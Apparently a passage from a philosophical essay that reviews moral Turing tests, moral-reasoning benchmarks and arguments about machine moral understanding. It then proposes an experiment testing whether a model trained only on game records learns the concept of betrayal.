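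Moral norms differ between cultures and between professions, so researchers need to decide whose judgement counts as the right answer. Haas and colleagues call this problem pluralism, and rewording the test questions does not solve it. They suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures.

### Judging the reasons

In 2000, Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell its moral judgements from a human being's. A machine might fail this test by giving noticeably better answers, so they also suggested asking which answers are more moral. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) reports an experiment of this kind with 299 American adults. Without knowing the source, the participants rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of human writers on almost every dimension,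 including virtue and trustworthiness.

*The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) examined how people tell a language model's answers from a person's. Thirty people answered 60 questions with a yes or no and a short justification. Some questions were about everyday choices, such as whether to wait for a sale before buying a computer, and others were about killing one person to save five. Two versions of GPT-3.5 answered the same questions 30 times each. Another 230 people read samples of the answers and guessed who had written each one. They were right 64% of the time when the answers came from people and the older version, and 71% of the time when they came from people and the newer version. A later account of the research, *A moral Turing test*, reports that detection was above chance but below 75% throughout, and finds no overall preference for human justifications.

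People preferred the machine's answers in the hardest moral cases and human answers in everyday ones. They also agreed less with any answer they believed came from a machine, whether or not it did. Many of the cues that revealed the models' answers were unrelated to ethics. The models wrote longer answers with fewer typing mistakes, rarely said "I", and tended to repeat the word "appropriate" from the question. When Garcia and colleagues shortened the older model's answers and added typing mistakes, detection fell below 60%. The test does not measure moral understanding, because a model can come closer to passing by misspelling words, and even a perfect score would show only that its justifications read well.

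*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives a reason to distrust justifications that read well. It sorts models' explanations by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Most adults reason at stage 4, which appeals to law and social order. The models' explanations clustered in stages 5 and 6, which appeal to social contracts and universal principles, and this hardly varied with the model's size or the dilemma. If the explanations reflected the models' reasoning, we would expect weaker models to reason less well. The uniformity suggests that the models had learned a way of talking about dilemmas.

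One can also check the content of a model's reasons. For *MoReBench* (2025), professional philosophers listed 10 to 30 points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and an automated judge checked models' answers against the lists. According to the blog post *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, models averaged 77.5% for avoiding harmful recommendations but 41.5% for weighing competing considerations.

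Zhu and Lazar think the benchmark underestimates the models. The philosophers had to list everything relevant, whereas the models had to write an essay, and a good essay leaves things out. When Zhu and Lazar asked models for lists too, the results improved greatly.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered in an essay | In a list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
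| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

They also found that 44% of the items on the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's own rule that items should be general. Rewriting those items raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, so the original results understated what models know about moral considerations. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, did better at listing considerations than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a task hardly separates models of such different ability, it probably measures something easy, such as knowing which topics usually come up in moral discussions. Zhu and Lazar distinguish this knowledge from the ability to organise considerations into an argument.

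In real situations, nobody points out which facts matter morally. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that models generally did better than ordinary people on standard dilemmas, which make the moral features obvious. Several models did worse than people when the dilemmas mixed those features with irrelevant details. This second test is closer to what McDowell meant by noticing what a situation calls for, and it is harder to pass by reciting principles.

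### Whether a machine could judge at all

Some philosophers think that no score on such tests could show moral understanding. Robert Sparrow argued in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021) that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it. On his view, a man deciding whether to move his mother into a care home is asking what he himself should do, not only what anyone in his situation should do, and nobody else can settle the question for him. Sparrow also argued that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. For example, "You will forgive yourself in time" means more from a woman who has had to forgive herself for the same choice than from a chatbot.

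This conflicts with Hare's claim that a person who says he ought to do something must say the same of anyone in a relevantly similar position. Hare could count the man's character and his history with his mother as part of his position, and a machine could take these into account. One can also accept Sparrow's point about personal advice without extending it to all of ethics, since the argument against keeping the tenant's deposit is equally good whoever makes it.

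In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argued that algorithms can't be moral agents because they feel nothing. She thinks nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. For a system without feelings, values would be only items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. The system could not value anything, so it could not act for moral reasons. If she is right, a machine could display all six of Hills's abilities and still lack the understanding that responsibility requires.

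Swoboda and Lauwaert could reply that ranking options and choosing accordingly is enough to value something. In their example, an honest customer who can't afford a book ranks stealing it below leaving without it, even though the shopkeeper is busy and there are no cameras. They also point to text-based games in which agents with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one. Véliz could accept those results and say that the agents still didn't care about anyone. They disagree about whether valuing requires caring, which better behaviour in games can't resolve.

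Part of the dispute comes from treating several abilities as one. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), current models lack moral competence if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. But even if a model isn't responsible for anything, we can still ask whether it can recognise a betrayal in a new case. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked on the *Nature* paper, believes that current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it.

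### A proposed experiment with three models

All the moral tests above use models pretrained on text, so they can't show whether training on rules alone brings a model any closer to ethical meaning. To test this, the experiment proposed here would measure how many labelled examples a model needs to recognise an ethical distinction. If earlier training has given the model something close to the concept, a few examples should be enough.

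The setting is a simulated world where players gather food, store it and send one another signals. The players start as random networks and learn by playing, and the signals have no meaning at first. A program records every event as a string of arbitrary codes. Researchers then train three networks of the same design and size on equal amounts of data:

- The *rule-only model* learns to predict the records.
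- The *shuffled model* learns from the same records with the events of each game in random order. It sees every event equally often but can't learn what leads to what.
- The *text model* learns from human writing.

The test uses betrayal as its ethical distinction. In a typical case, Red sends a signal that players have come to use before guarding a neighbour's store, Blue leaves to look for food, and Red empties Blue's store. People read descriptions of many such episodes and mark the betrayals, and the researchers keep only the episodes on which nearly everyone agrees. The two models trained on records receive the episodes as codes. The text model can't process these codes, so it receives plain English descriptions without words like "promise" or "steal".

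Each network also has to learn an arbitrary distinction as complex as betrayal. For instance, an episode might fit the category if one player signals from the eastern half of the map, another then crosses water, and the first later picks up food from an even-numbered square. Researchers would adjust this rule until untrained networks needed as many examples to learn it as to learn betrayal. Even-numbered squares don't matter to the players, so a second comparison should use a category that affects their scores but has no moral significance, such as whether a tired player will reach food in time.

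The result for each model is the ratio

A = (examples needed for the arbitrary distinction) / (examples needed for betrayal)

where "needed" means needed to classify 90% of new episodes correctly. The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read it.

| Model | Betrayal | Arbitrary distinction | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-only | 200 | 400 | 2 |
| Shuffled | 800 | 800 | 1 |
| Text | 20 | 600 | 30 |

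Here the rule-only model needs half as many examples as the shuffled model to learn even the arbitrary distinction, because it has already learned how the game works. Only the further halving, from 400 examples to 200, is specific to betrayal. To cover Hills's fourth ability, the new episodes should include betrayals that differ in form from those in the examples, such as sending a false signal that leads another player into a trap.

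Two earlier experiments used parts of this design, but neither used an ethical distinction. Vafa and colleagues trained networks further on 100 labelled strings to find out which distinctions they learned easily. Hu and colleagues compared brackets with sequences that kept the frequencies but broke the matching rule.

The main views lead to different expectations about the rule-only model:

| View | Expected result |
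|---|---|
| Form alone cannot give meaning | Searle's argument predicts nothing, since it allows any performance without understanding. The relabelling argument allows an advantage, but only for what the records themselves distinguish. |
| Meaning is a role in reasoning | An advantage if betrayal has regular causes and effects in the game, and a much larger one for the text model. |
| Training history gives states their content | An advantage only if tracking betrayal helped the model predict events during training. |
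| Reasoning alone leads to ethics | An advantage that grows as the model reasons better, even if betrayal has no later effects in the game. |
| Norms arise from repeated interaction | An advantage if players meet again and can retaliate, and little or none if they never do. |

A second run in which players never recognise one another would help to distinguish between these views. Betrayals would then have no consequences for later encounters, so if the views based on training history and interaction are right, the advantage should shrink or disappear. A rationalist would have more reason to expect it to survive, though rationalists in ethics have not committed to predictions about neural networks.

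Human text could spoil the result in several ways. If a language model controlled the players, their moves would reflect what it had read about promises and revenge. The same would happen if researchers started the rule-only model from the weights of a text-pretrained one, or used records of games between people. Event codes such as "steal" would be a problem only if some part of the system had seen English. To check for this, researchers could replace all the codes with random ones and train again. A rule-only model's score should change no more than it normally does between runs. Researchers would also have to keep the episodes out of the text model's training data, or that model might remember the answers.

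The labels are a subtler leak, because they come from people. Researchers also decide that players can own food and send signals, and if they design the world with betrayal in mind, betrayal may be easy to find in it. The arbitrary distinctions only partly control for this. It would help if one team built the world and another team chose the ethical distinctions without having seen it.

Even a large advantage for the rule-only model wouldn't settle whether it grasps ethical meaning, because sorting episodes is closest to predicting people's verdicts. The network can't explain its verdicts in words, but researchers could change one event at a time to see whether a verdict depends on the broken promise or on something that usually accompanies it. They could also let the network play the game. If it learned to recognise betrayal but still emptied its neighbours' stores whenever that raised its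 score, it would be like the person who can identify cruelty but sees no reason to refrain from it. If it left the stores alone, that would be weak evidence of understanding, since training on insecure code can also change a model's conduct without teaching it anything about ethics.

The relabelling problem would also remain. If the researchers told the labellers that the records came from a parlour game in which bluffing is part of the fun, most would no longer call Red's act a betrayal, but the rule-only model would still classify it as one.
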